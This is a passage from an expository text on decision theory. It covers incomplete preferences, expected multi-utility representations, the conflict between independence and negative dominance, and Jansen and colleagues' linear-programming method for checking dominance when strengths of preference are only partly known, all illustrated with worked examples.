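The converse also holds. The theorem requires the outcomes to form a compact metric space. Any finite set qualifies, as do all the sums from £0 to £70, but sums of money without an upper limit do not.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result for finitely many outcomes, and the argument shows why the theorem is true. If we write each lottery as a list of probabilities, $p-q$ is the move from $q$ to $p$. Suppose another move, from $q'$ to $p'$, has the same direction, so that $\alpha(p-q)=(1-\alpha)(p'-q')$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Then

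$$\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q'=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p'.$$

By independence, $p\succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q'$ is at least as good as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)q'$. Since $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q'$ is the same lottery as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p'$, independence also implies that $p\succsim q$ exactly when $p'\succsim q'$. So whether a move from one lottery to another is favourable depends only on its direction. The favourable directions form a convex cone, which is closed by continuity. For any direction outside the cone, a flat surface separates it from the cone. This surface corresponds to a utility function whose expectation never falls along a favourable direction but does fall along the one outside. $U$ is the set of all these functions.

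The walker needs only two functions, with the comfortable walk at 7.5 and at 9. We could add one with the comfortable walk at 8 without changing the preferences represented, because it is a weighted average of the other two. We can also change the unit and zero of each function separately. Apart from these changes and adding limits of functions, the set is unique. More exactly, two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once we add all the constant functions to each.

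### Differences from even lotteries

Given such preferences, we can use the bridging condition for even gambles to define comparisons of differences. Let $ab\succsim cd$ mean that $\langle a,d\rangle$ is at least as good as $\langle b,c\rangle$. The theorem and the same rearrangement as for a single utility function show that this holds exactly when $u(a)-u(b)\geq u(c)-u(d)$ for every $u$ in $U$. The comparisons of differences therefore have a multi-utility representation with real-valued functions, without Pivato's extra conditions.

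Independence does the work of those conditions. Recall the woman who had not compared a single bicycle step with a single guitar step. Call the bicycles $b_0,b_1,b_2$ and the guitars $g_0,g_1,g_2$, from worst to best. In terms of lotteries, her judgements were $b_1\sim\langle b_0,b_2\rangle$, $g_1\sim\langle g_0,g_2\rangle$ and $\langle b_2,g_0\rangle\succ\langle b_0,g_2\rangle$. To compare the single steps, we compare $\langle b_1,g_0\rangle$ with $\langle b_0,g_1\rangle$. Replacing the middle prizes with their equivalent gambles gives

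$$\tfrac14b_0+\tfrac14b_2+\tfrac12g_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12b_0+\tfrac14g_0+\tfrac14g_2.$$

Both contain $\tfrac14b_0+\tfrac14g_0$. Removing this common part leaves $\langle b_2,g_0\rangle$ and $\langle b_0,g_2\rangle$, and she prefers the former. So her preferences between lotteries already include the missing comparison.

We can't always recover her preferences between lotteries from how she compares these differences. Suppose the outcomes are £0, £10 and £45, where £0 has utility 0 and £45 has utility 1. One woman's utility functions give £10 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and another's give it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. The two women agree on every comparison of differences, since all their functions make the step from £10 to £45 greater than the step from £0 to £10. But only the second woman prefers £10 for certain to a 0.15 chance of £45, because some of the first woman's functions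 give £10 a utility below 0.15.

### Strict preferences and ties

If the chance of rain is exactly 0.25, going without the umbrella is worth 7.5. One of the walker's two functions then gives both options the same value, and the other gives the umbrella a higher value. Under Dubra and colleagues' representation, she strictly prefers the umbrella. But if she maximised only the function that values the comfortable walk at 7.5, she might leave the umbrella at home.

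Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, avoids this by starting from strict preference. It must be transitive and satisfy independence, no lottery may be preferred to itself, and at least one lottery must be preferred to another. The continuity axiom now requires that a strict preference survive any small enough change to either lottery. These axioms hold if and only if there is a compact set $U$ of continuous functions, which all strictly agree on at least one pair of lotteries, such that

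$$p\succ q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E_u(p)>E_u(q)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Two further axioms ensure that $p\sim q$ exactly when every utility function in the set gives $p$ and $q$ the same expected utility, which separates indifference from indecision. Suppose we pick two lotteries, one preferred to the other, and scale every function so that the preferred lottery has expected utility 1 and the other has 0. Then any two sets of functions that represent the same preferences have the same closed convex hull.

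The walker now has no preference at a 0.25 chance of rain, although she prefers the umbrella at any higher chance. This violates Dubra and colleagues' continuity axiom. Under their representation, she strictly prefers the umbrella at 0.25 but not at any lower chance, which violates Evren's continuity axiom. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that someone with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both kinds of continuity unless she has no strict preferences.

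The two versions differ only at exact ties for the walker, but the difference can matter more in other cases. One example is the person who judged jobs by salary and holiday, with one function for each. On Evren's version, she does not prefer a job that pays £4,000 more with the same holiday, because the holiday function ranks the two jobs equal. Evren accepts this kind of drawback to get a more tractable theory. We can avoid it in this case by giving both goods at least a little weight in each function.

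Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni also start from strict preference, but define weak preference from it in a way that satisfies Dubra and colleagues' theorem. Evren points out that this leaves it unclear which relation should guide choice, because someone can weakly prefer lottery A to lottery B, and not B to A, without strictly preferring A to B.

### Dropping transitivity as well

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) keeps independence and continuity but drops completeness and transitivity. The utility functions then form groups, called coalitions. A lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$ exactly when every coalition contains a function that gives $p$ at least as high an expected utility as $q$.

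If every coalition has just one member, this is the representation of Dubra and colleagues. If there is only one coalition, $p$ is at least as good as $q$ whenever at least one function in it gives $p$ an expected value at least as high as that of $q$. Suppose the coalition contains two functions, $x$ and $x^2$, where $x$ is the amount of money in pounds. Then £50 is at least as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing, because the two have the same expected value under $x$. The gamble is at least as good as £60, because it has a higher expected value under $x^2$. But £60 is strictly better than £50, because it is higher under both functions. These preferences are complete, and strict preference is transitive, but weak preference is not.

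For complete preferences, any two coalitions must share a function. If strict preferences also never form a cycle, we can choose the coalitions so that one function belongs to all of them. Hara and colleagues show that even such preferences can produce a reversal found in experiments, in which someone prefers the safer of two bets but would sell it for less than the riskier one. The reversal is therefore possible without giving up independence, though they do not test whether this explains the experiments.

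### Incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes

When the probabilities are unknown, a person may be undecided because of her beliefs, her tastes or both. Theorists often study this with acts that assign a lottery to each state, a device due to Frank Anscombe and Aumann. If only her beliefs are incomplete, one utility function and a set of probabilities can represent her preferences. If only her tastes are incomplete, one probability function and a set of utilities can. When both are incomplete, the general representation is a set of probability–utility pairs, and she prefers one act to another when it has higher expected utility for every pair.

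Nau discusses an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A representation of partially ordered preferences*, which we can put in terms of prizes. A woman may win a holiday, with utility 1, a theatre ticket, or nothing, with utility 0. Two pairs represent her preferences:

| | probability of rain | utility of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| first pair | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| second pair | 0.3 | 0.4 |

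We can't separate this set into a set of probabilities and a set of utilities without losing some of her preferences. Under both pairs, the ticket ranks at least as high as a bet that pays the holiday if it rains. But if we combine the probability 0.3 with the utility 0.1, the bet ranks higher.

The set separates when every probability in it can go with every utility in it. This always holds if either beliefs or tastes are complete. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, show that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when beliefs or tastes are complete. If both are incomplete, the set still separates when she gives only judgements about how likely the states are and judgements about prizes with known chances. But a single judgement that mixes the two, such as one comparing the ticket with the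 bet on rain, can make the allowed probabilities depend on the utility. Nau notes that people often assess beliefs and tastes independently, but finds no compelling axioms for always keeping them separate.

Another problem is that the average of two pairs may not be a pair. If we average the two pairs' expected utilities for each prize in each state, the probability of rain becomes 0.2, and the ticket has utility 0.325 in rain and about 0.23 in dry weather. This average agrees with all her preferences, but it is not a pair because the ticket's utility depends on the weather. Now suppose she adds that the ticket is strictly better than a 0.1 chance of the holiday and strictly worse than a 0.4 chance. This excludes both original pairs and leaves only the averages between them. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore settle for utilities that are "almost state-independent", since some averages are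 as close to the original pairs as we like.

Nau uses weak preference and stronger continuity, which keeps the set closed, but finds another problem. The usual axiom of state-independence carries a preference between two constant lotteries from one event to others. With incomplete preferences, there may be few such preferences to carry. In Nau's example, an act $X$ pays nothing in state 1, the ticket in state 2 and the holiday in state 3. A woman thinks each state has probability at least 0.1 and that $X$ is at least as good as an even chance of the holiday. Two further judgements require that

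$$EU(X)-0.5\geq P(1)(0.9-t), \qquad EU(X)-0.5\geq P(2)(t-0.1),$$

where $t$ is the utility of the ticket. Whatever $t$ is, at least one of the right-hand sides is positive, so every pair that fits her judgements gives $X$ an expected utility above 0.5. The lowest possible value is about 0.564. But the axioms commit her only to 0.5, because they also allow functions on which the ticket is worth more in state 1 than in state 2.

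Nau proposes a stronger axiom of state-independence, which also carries over preferences that appear only as part of a mixture. Probability–utility pairs and their averages then represent the preferences exactly. Teddy Seidenfeld suggested instead that she should prefer $p$ to $q$ whenever the axioms rule out a preference for $q$ over $p$. Nau replies that someone with incomplete preferences may leave $p$ and $q$ uncompared. That is a fair point about the axioms, but a person who intends to maximise expected utility with the same tastes in every state has no reason to reject the higher bound.

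In 2013 Galaabaatar and Karni gave axioms for sets of pairs based on strict preference, including the cases where only beliefs or only tastes are incomplete.

### What the set forbids and leaves open

Under a set of utilities, a person may not choose an option if she strictly prefers another available one. The walker must therefore take her umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.3. At 0.2 she may take it or leave it, and Nau stresses that choosing one does not mean she prefers it. She could take the umbrella one day and leave it the next without any change in her preferences.

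The options an agent may choose can depend on whether she can toss a coin. In an example of Evren's, an academic called Klaus must book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both at lower quality. Suppose the specialist in the food she prefers has utility 1, the other specialist 0, and the mixed restaurant 0.4. Klaus has no preference between any two of the restaurants, so pairwise comparison allows him to book the mixed one. But a coin toss between the two specialists has expected utility 0.5 whichever food the guest prefers, so he prefers it to the mixed restaurant.

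Evren proves that when the available lotteries include every mixture of one another, the undominated ones are exactly those that maximise some function in the set of functions, provided that set is convex and represents strict preference. When mixtures are not available, the mixed restaurant is undominated but maximises none of the functions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, would exclude it, because they admit only options that maximise expected utility for some pair of a probability and a utility function in the set they consider.

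### The conflict with negative dominance

Klaus prefers the toss to the mixed restaurant, but he doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss to the mixed restaurant. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) argues that such preferences are hard to accept. Negative dominance requires anyone who strictly prefers one lottery to another to strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory satisfies this when preferences are complete.

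Suppose a woman likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write $(x,y)$ for a gain of $x$ apples and $y$ oranges. She has no preference between keeping what she has, $(0,0)$, and either of the trades $(4,-2)$ and $(-2,4)$. Suppose also that when she gambles on one kind of fruit, with the other held fixed, she cares only about the average. Independence can then force her to prefer a coin toss between the two trades to keeping what she has.

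1. An even gamble on winning or losing four apples is as good as $(0,0)$, and so is one on four oranges. By independence, an equal chance of $(4,0)$, $(-4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$ is also as good as $(0,0)$.
2. Replace $(-4,0)$ with $(-4,4)$, and $(0,-4)$ with $(4,-4)$. Both changes add fruit and take nothing away, so the new lottery is better than $(0,0)$.
3. The new lottery contains an even gamble between $(0,4)$ and $(-4,4)$, which is as good as $(-2,4)$. The rest is an even gamble between $(4,0)$ and $(4,-4)$, which is as good as $(4,-2)$.

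So a coin toss between $(-2,4)$ and $(4,-2)$ is better than $(0,0)$, although neither result is better than $(0,0)$. Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if she accepts some exchanges of apples for oranges, and even if she dislikes risk in gambles on one fruit, as long as each such gamble is exactly as good as some sure amount of that fruit.

She could avoid the conflict by being undecided about gambles on a single fruit as well. Lederman proves that the set of all utility functions that never fall when she gets more fruit satisfies both independence and negative dominance. But then she would have no preference between keeping what she has and a toss that wins her a hundred apples or loses her one. Another way out is to require that whenever she is undecided about two trades, she is also undecided about everything between them. Since $(1,1)$ lies between these trades and is clearly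 better than nothing, she would have to make up her mind about at least one of them. Lederman finds it implausible that she could be undecided about giving up oranges for apples but not about the reverse. Some philosophers would treat the conflict as a reason to reject incomplete preferences altogether.

Lederman explores a theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. On this theory, a lottery is as good as its average only if all its outcomes are comparable with one another. A toss between $(4,4)$ and $(-2,-2)$ is as good as $(1,1)$, but the toss between the two trades is not, although it has the same average. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent, and that it can still require her to prefer stochastically dominant lotteries. But on this theory the four-outcome lottery in the first step is not as good as $(0,0)$, though each half of it is. Lederman admits that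 the usual explanations for violating independence, such as caring about security, don't apply here.

Lederman defends negative dominance by pointing out that the woman will take home only one of the lottery's results, never the lottery itself. But she has to choose before she knows the result, and at that point the toss is worth taking at every exchange rate she takes seriously. If she accepted a hundred such tosses, she would have a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges. Negative dominance allows her to prefer the whole series, since most of its results are clear gains, but forbids her to prefer any single toss to nothing. This doesn't refute the axiom, because only the series spreads risk. But someone who already accepts independence, and whose only difficulty is fixing an exchange rate, has more reason to give up negative dominance.

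## Choosing when strengths of preference are only partly known

The theorems on incomplete preferences begin with a person's preferences between lotteries and derive a set of utility functions. An adviser often has to work in the other direction. Her client has ranked some outcomes, compared some improvements, and knows something about the probabilities, and now wants to know which act to choose. In 2018 Jansen and colleagues worked out a procedure for this. They record the client's judgements, check that at least one utility function fits them, and then compare the acts under every function that fits.

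A fourth walker has put no numbers on the three outcomes of the walk, but she ranks the very comfortable walk ($a$) above the comfortable one ($b$), and the comfortable one above the miserable one ($c$). The chance of rain is now 0.4. If she leaves her umbrella at home (act $X$), she gets $a$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise $c$. If she takes it (act $Y$), she gets $b$ for certain. Since the unit and zero of utility are arbitrary, we can give $a$ the utility 1 and $c$ the utility 0, and write $t$ for the utility of $b$. The expected utility of $X$ is then 0.6 and that of $Y$ is $t$. If she maximises expected utility, she should leave the umbrella when $t$ is below 0.6 and take it when $t$ is above 0.6, so we need to know what her judgements imply about $t$.

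### Recording the judgements

A preference system consists of a set of outcomes and two relations. The relation $R_1$ contains the pair $(a,b)$ if a person judges $a$ to be at least as good as $b$. The relation $R_2$ contains the pair of pairs $((a,b),(c,d))$ if she judges that exchanging $b$ for $a$ is at least as great an improvement as exchanging $d$ for $c$. Both relations are reflexive and transitive, but either may leave pairs uncompared. She can therefore be precise about outcomes she knows well and vague about others. Comparisons may also be missing because an observer doesn't know them, for example if a company has seen only a few of a customer's choices.

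$R_2$ compares only exchanges that $R_1$ ranks as improvements or as no loss. But someone who can't rank two flats may still be sure that swapping one for the other would be a smaller improvement than doubling her salary. The definition excludes this judgement, although it is only one more linear inequality between utilities and the calculations below could easily include it.

A utility function $u$ is admissible if it agrees with all of a person's recorded judgments. When she judges $a$ at least as good as $b$, the function must satisfy $u(a)\geq u(b)$, with equality exactly when she finds the two equally good. When she judges one exchange at least as great an improvement as another, its difference in utility must be at least as large, again with equality exactly when she judges the two equal. An admissible function may also rank outcomes that she left unranked. Jansen and colleagues keep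 all the admissible functions, so the adviser doesn't have to pick one.

### Checking that the judgements are consistent

If no function is admissible, she has to withdraw a judgement before anyone can advise her. With finitely many outcomes, we can check this by solving a single linear programme, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The variables are the utilities of the outcomes and a margin $\varepsilon$, all between 0 and 1. We make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible subject to these constraints:

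- $u(a)-u(b)\geq\varepsilon$ whenever she strictly prefers $a$ to $b$;
- $[u(a)-u(b)]-[u(c)-u(d)]\geq\varepsilon$ whenever she judges the first improvement strictly greater than the second;
- the corresponding utilities or differences are equal whenever she judges two outcomes or two improvements equal.

An admissible function exists exactly when the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive. If it is positive, the utilities in the solution satisfy every strict judgement by at least that margin, so they form an admissible function. Conversely, an admissible function with values between 0 and 1 satisfies each strict judgement by some positive amount. Because there are finitely many judgements, the smallest of these amounts is positive, and $\varepsilon$ can be at least that large.

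Suppose the walker adds that going from $b$ to $a$ is a greater improvement than going from $c$ to $b$. The step from $c$ to $b$ must be at least $\varepsilon$, and the step from $b$ to $a$ must exceed it by at least $\varepsilon$, so the second step is at least $2\varepsilon$. The two steps add up to at least $3\varepsilon$, and their sum can't exceed 1. The largest margin is therefore 1/3, with utilities of 1 for $a$, 1/3 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Because this margin is positive, her judgements are consistent.

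This solution maximizes the margin and does not estimate $t$. With the ranking alone, the largest margin is 1/2, and the solution puts $b$ exactly halfway between $a$ and $c$ only because even spacing makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The walker has said nothing to suggest that $b$ is in the middle.

No utilities fit the judgements of the woman mentioned earlier, who judged all four steps from £0 to £70 equal but also judged going from £25 to £70 a greater improvement than going from £0 to £25. If each step has size $s$, the last judgement requires $2s-2s\geq\varepsilon$, so the largest margin is zero. Fishburn's test gives the same result, because some list of her judgements cancels when we add up the inequalities. Linear programming software can also produce such a list, because it reports a weight for each constraint, and the conflicting judgements are those with non-zero weights.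 An adviser can then show the client those few judgements instead of asking her to reconsider everything.

### Dominance under every admissible utility

Once her judgements are consistent, we can compare acts. Act $X$ dominates act $Y$ if its expected utility is at least as high for every admissible function:

$$E_P(u(X))\geq E_P(u(Y))\quad\text{for every admissible } u.$$

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) defines this relation, called generalised stochastic dominance, for a known probability distribution $P$. The definition can also ignore differences in utility below a chosen threshold, which here is zero. In 1998 Danielson and Ekenberg had proposed a similar rule, preferring one act to another when its expected utility is higher by at least a set amount for every combination of utilities and probabilities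 that fits the person's statements. But the kinds of statement they allowed can't always express comparisons of improvements.

There are usually infinitely many admissible functions, but we only need to examine the one least favourable to $X$. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the outcomes and $u_i$ the utility of $a_i$. We solve

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\bigl[P(X=a_i)-P(Y=a_i)\bigr],$$

with the same constraints as before, except that $\varepsilon$ is now fixed at zero, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The sum is the difference between the two expected utilities, so $X$ dominates $Y$ exactly when the minimum is at least zero. To find out whether $Y$ dominates $X$, we exchange the two acts and solve the programme again.

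For the walker, the difference is $0.6-t$. The results depend on what she has said about the two steps:

| her judgements | possible $t$ | smallest advantage of $X$ | smallest advantage of $Y$ | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranking only | 0 to 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | neither dominates |
| step from $b$ to $a$ is greater | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | $X$ dominates |
| steps are equal | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | $X$ dominates |
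| step from $c$ to $b$ is greater | 0.5 to 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | neither dominates |

The ranking alone allows $b$ to be almost as good as $a$, in which case she should take the umbrella, or hardly better than $c$, in which case she should leave it. A single judgement about strength of preference is enough to show that she should leave it if it puts $t$ below 1/2. If the judgement puts $t$ above 1/2, the choice remains open, because $t$ could still be on either side of 0.6. If the two steps are equal, only one utility function remains, and expected utility ranks every pair of acts on these outcomes, whatever their probabilities.

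Strict judgements rule out the end points of these ranges, such as $t=0.5$ in the second row, but the programme includes them. Including them does no harm, because if a function at the end of the range gave $Y$ a higher expected utility than $X$, so would some admissible function close to it.

When the best and worst utilities are fixed, the minimum shows by how much $X$ dominates $Y$. The 2018 version of the programme doesn't fix them, so it allows a function that gives every outcome the same utility, and the minimum is never above zero. That version shows only whether $X$ dominates $Y$, but it works even if the person has not ranked any outcome as best or worst. To use the normalised version in such a case, we can add two imaginary outcomes, one better than all the others and one worse.

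### Dominance as a list of judgements

We can also establish dominance without mentioning utilities. Write the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$ as a list. Changing from $Y$ to $X$ changes the list from $(0,1,0)$ to $(0.6,0,0.4)$, a shift of $(0.6,-1,0.4)$. Each judgement also corresponds to a shift, one that can't lower the expectation of any admissible function:

| judgement | shift in the chances of $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
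|---|---|
| $a$ is better than $b$ | $(1,-1,0)$ |
| $b$ is better than $c$ | $(0,1,-1)$ |
| the step from $b$ to $a$ is greater than the step from $c$ to $b$ | $(1,-2,1)$ |

The last shift changes expected utility by $u(a)-2u(b)+u(c)$, which is the upper step minus the lower step. Since

$$(0.6,\,-1,\,0.4)=0.4\,(1,\,-2,\,1)+0.2\,(1,\,-1,\,0),$$

the change from $Y$ to $X$ is a combination of shifts that her judgements support. Imagine that she starts with the umbrella and a comfortable walk for certain. We first replace a 0.8 chance of $b$ with a 0.4 chance of $a$ and a 0.4 chance of $c$, which her comparison of the two steps supports. That leaves a 0.2 chance of $b$, which we replace with a 0.2 chance of $a$, because she prefers $a$. She now has exactly the chances she would have without the umbrella.

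Such a combination, with no negative weights, exists exactly when $X$ dominates $Y$. This follows from the duality theorem of linear programming and uses the same geometry as Nau's cone of favourable directions and Aryal's ledger. If no combination exists, some admissible function ranks $Y$ above $X$. With the ranking alone, for instance, neither available shift can increase the chance of the worst outcome, so no combination of them produces the 0.4 in the last place. She might then want the umbrella, because her function could have $t$ close to 1.

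The minimum of 0.1 is also the largest rise in the chance of rain for which $X$ still dominates $Y$. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 moves a chance of 0.1 from $a$ to $c$ if she has no umbrella. The shift from $Y$ to $X$ becomes $(0.5,-1,0.5)$, which is half of $(1,-2,1)$, so $X$ still dominates. Any further rise would leave the choice open.

An adviser may find the list of judgements more useful than the minimum. A client can't easily check a claim about every admissible utility function, but she can say whether she still holds the two judgements behind the advice.

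### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The forecast may give only a range for the chance of rain, say from 0.35 to 0.45. The set of probability distributions compatible with this information is called a credal set. We now require $X$ to have at least as high an expected utility as $Y$ for every combination of an admissible function and a distribution in the set.

Utilities and probabilities now both vary, and the difference in expected utility contains their products, so a single linear programme cannot minimise it. But for any fixed utility function, the difference is linear in the probabilities, so it is smallest at a corner of the credal set. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, prove that it is enough to solve the earlier programme once at each corner and take the lowest result. If the walker judges the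 upper step greater, the minimum is 0.15 when the chance of rain is 0.35 and 0.05 when it is 0.45. Both are positive, so leaving the umbrella dominates across the whole range.

The number of corners can be a problem, because some kinds of credal set can have as many corners as there are ways to order the states. Other kinds have very few. For example, if we know only that four states are in decreasing order of probability, there are just four corners: all the probability is on the first state, or it is split equally among the first two, the first three, or all four.

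This credal set appears in an example from Jansen and colleagues' 2018 work, about a woman with three job offers. Her monthly salary and benefits in each job depend on which of four economic scenarios occurs, so there are twelve possible outcomes. She ranks one outcome above another if its salary is at least as high and its benefits include all of the other's. She counts one exchange as at least as great an improvement as another if it raises her salary by at least as much, its starting benefits are all among the other's starting benefits, and its final benefits include all of the other's final benefits. For example, going from 1,000 a month to 1,700 and gaining child care is a greater improvement than going from 2,000 to 2,500 with the same benefits.

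Her judgements are consistent, with a largest margin of 0.037, but none of the jobs dominates another. The first job has the best of the twelve outcomes in the first scenario and the worst in the fourth. If the first scenario is certain, the first job is the best choice. If all four are equally likely and she cares about little except avoiding the worst outcome, either of the other jobs is better. Even certainty about the first scenario doesn't determine which of those two is better, because one pays more and the other offers benefits that the higher-paying job lacks.

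When one act dominates all the others, we can recommend it as optimal. Otherwise, Jansen and colleagues keep every act that no other act strictly dominates, which here includes all three jobs. Keeping an act means only that her information gives no reason to reject it.

### Reaching a decision with few questions

Asking someone to compare every pair of improvements would take far too long. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) gives a count of 45 questions for ranking ten outcomes in pairs, but 4,950 for comparing all the exchanges between them. The second figure includes exchanges for the worse and exchanges of an outcome for itself. Once the person has ranked the ten outcomes without ties, only 45 improvements remain, but these still form 990 pairs. The paper therefore proposes two methods that use only the ranking questions.

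In time elicitation, a computer measures how long the decision maker takes to answer each question. A quick answer counts as a sign of a strong preference. If she takes no longer to choose between $a$ and $b$ than between $c$ and $d$, we record her first preference as at least as strong as her second. The paper compares her to a jewellery trader, who can rank two very different gems at a glance but needs special tools for two that look alike. If her times match her strengths of preference exactly, asking about every pair of outcomes reveals her whole preference system.

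Some theory supports using times in this way. *Time will tell* (2018) models choices that take longer when the utilities of the options are closer. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) represents strength of preference by differences in utility, and ease of comparison by the absolute size of those differences. When both representations hold, a person's ranking and the ease of her comparisons together determine her strengths of preference.

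However, this requires ease of comparison to depend only on the difference in utility. Anyone can choose £16 over £15 at once, although the extra pound is worth little, but it may take weeks to compare two houses that differ greatly in value. Butler and colleagues found that people similarly confuse strength of preference with certainty when they report their preferences. Time elicitation seems safest when the outcomes are all of one kind and equally hard to judge.

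A shorter version skips the questions whose answers follow from transitivity and fills in the missing times by assuming that their reciprocals add up. If the walker takes 2 seconds to choose between $a$ and $b$ and 3 seconds between $b$ and $c$, then 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so she would need 1.2 seconds for $a$ and $c$. The reciprocals behave like differences in utility and would put $t$ at 0.4 here, although the method records only which step is greater. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. A check of her difference comparisons should also test additivity, which this version assumes.

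In label elicitation, she instead gives each preference a label from 1 to $r$, where a higher label means a stronger preference. She uses other labels if she is indifferent, can't rank the two outcomes, or can rank them but can't say how strongly she prefers one. If one improvement has a higher label than another, we record it as greater. If two have the same positive label, we don't record how they compare, because improvements of different sizes may share a label when there are only a few. If she uses the labels correctly, what we record is part of her true system.

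To recover the rest, she can relabel the improvements that shared a label, and repeat this until she finds no more differences among them. Two labels are enough, but the method can then take many rounds. With ten outcomes and five labels, it takes at most 25. Labelling doesn't require the assumption about times, but people may still confuse how strong a preference is with how sure they are of it.

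Either method can stop early. Each correct answer can only remove functions from the admissible set, so an act that is at least as good as all the others under every admissible function will remain so after later answers. We can therefore check for dominance after each answer and stop as soon as one act dominates the rest. The walker could stop after labelling her preference for $a$ over $b$ with a 2 and her preference for $b$ over $c$ with a 1. She would know that no other act is better, though further answers might show that another is equally good.

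The authors illustrate this with two acts, four equally likely states and eight different outcomes. Ranking all eight outcomes in pairs would take up to 28 questions. They ask only about the two outcomes that compete in each state:

| state | act with the better outcome | label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 2 |
| 2 | second | 1 |
| 3 | second | 2 |
| 4 | first | 3 |

The first act's advantage in state 1 is greater than the second act's in state 2, and its advantage in state 4 is greater than the second act's in state 3. The first act therefore dominates after four questions. We compared the labels without adding them, because they show only an order. If the labels had been 3 and 1 for the first act's advantages and 2 and 2 for the second's, they would not have settled the choice. The argument also holds when the probabilities are unequal, as long as state 1 is at least as likely as state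 2 and state 4 at least as likely as state 3.

With more than two acts, it is less obvious which questions to ask first. In a simulation with a third act, asking about pairs in random order took a median of 14 questions to reach a decision. Ordering the pairs by how 100 simulated earlier users had ranked them reduced this to 12. In another simulation, the earlier users fell into two groups with opposite tastes, and using each person's answers so far to predict the rest reduced the median from 15 to 11. These savings are modest, and the paper notes that the original four questions would again have been enough, because the third act gave the same outcomes with the same chances as the second.

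### Between stochastic dominance and expected utility

Suppose a person has made no difference comparisons, so that $R_2$ holds only between each exchange and itself. Generalised stochastic dominance then essentially becomes first-order stochastic dominance. If her ranking is complete, one act dominates another when it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each outcome or something better. Without the umbrella, the walker has a 0.6 chance of $a$ and a 0.6 chance of at least $b$. With it, those chances are 0 and 1, so neither act dominates.

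Act A first-order dominates act B if we can turn B's probabilities into A's by moving probability only from worse outcomes to better ones. If the ranking is incomplete, checking this directly would mean comparing the two acts' chances of producing an outcome in each set that includes everything at least as good as its members. There can be an enormous number of such sets, but the linear programme checks for dominance without listing them.

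Dominance can rank more gambles when it also uses difference comparisons. For example, if the outcomes are sums of money and she judges that each extra pound is worth no more than the one before, the rule becomes second-order stochastic dominance. This ranks one gamble at least as high as another when its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that rises with money but never gets steeper. If she can make this judgement only for some of the sums, the rule is somewhere between first-order and second-order dominance.

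At the other extreme, her comparisons satisfy the axioms of Krantz and colleagues. Once we fix the unit and zero, only one admissible function remains, so dominance ranks all acts by their expected utility. Jansen and colleagues cite the definition of a positive-difference structure for this case, which is appropriate because $R_2$ compares only improvements. The walker who judges her two steps equal is a small example. The axioms are sufficient but not necessary, since any judgements that leave a single function have the same effect. The woman who fixed the values of £0, £10, £25 and £70 with two exact equalities would also rank all acts that pay those sums, although her outcomes violate solvability.

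### Why this does not derive expected utility

The definition of dominance already takes the expectation of each admissible function. All the criteria in the 2018 work are based on the assumption that if we knew the utilities and probabilities exactly, the best act would be the one with the highest expected utility. In the second limiting case, where only one function remains, the rule maximizes expected utility because of this assumption, so the case does not prove that sufficiently precise strengths of preference imply expected utility.

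Beth could satisfy every axiom on differences and still reject the result. Suppose she judges the step from the worst outcome to the comfortable walk equal to the step from the comfortable walk to the best outcome, so that $v$ is 1/2 for the comfortable walk. She chooses by the expectation of $\sqrt{v}$, which is about 0.71 with the umbrella and 0.6 without it, so she takes the umbrella. Dominance implies that she should leave it. Carla, who has the same $v$, also takes the umbrella if she gives a 0.6 chance of the best outcome a weight below 0.5.

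The list of shifts shows where they disagree with the rule. Both accept any shift from a worse outcome to a better one, so both respect first-order stochastic dominance. But they reject the step from a comparison of improvements to the shift $(1,-2,1)$, which replaces $b$ for certain with an even gamble between $a$ and $c$. That step is the bridging condition for even gambles, and it needs a separate argument.

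An adviser who doesn't want to assume the condition can ask the walker whether an even chance of $a$ or $c$ would be at least as good as $b$. If she says yes and accepts independence, the same two replacements as before show that she should leave the umbrella at home. This argument uses her answer about the gamble instead of her comparison of the two steps. If she says no, the adviser should not use that comparison to choose between gambles for her, and her ranking alone doesn't determine whether she should take the umbrella.

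## Choosing when dominance leaves several options

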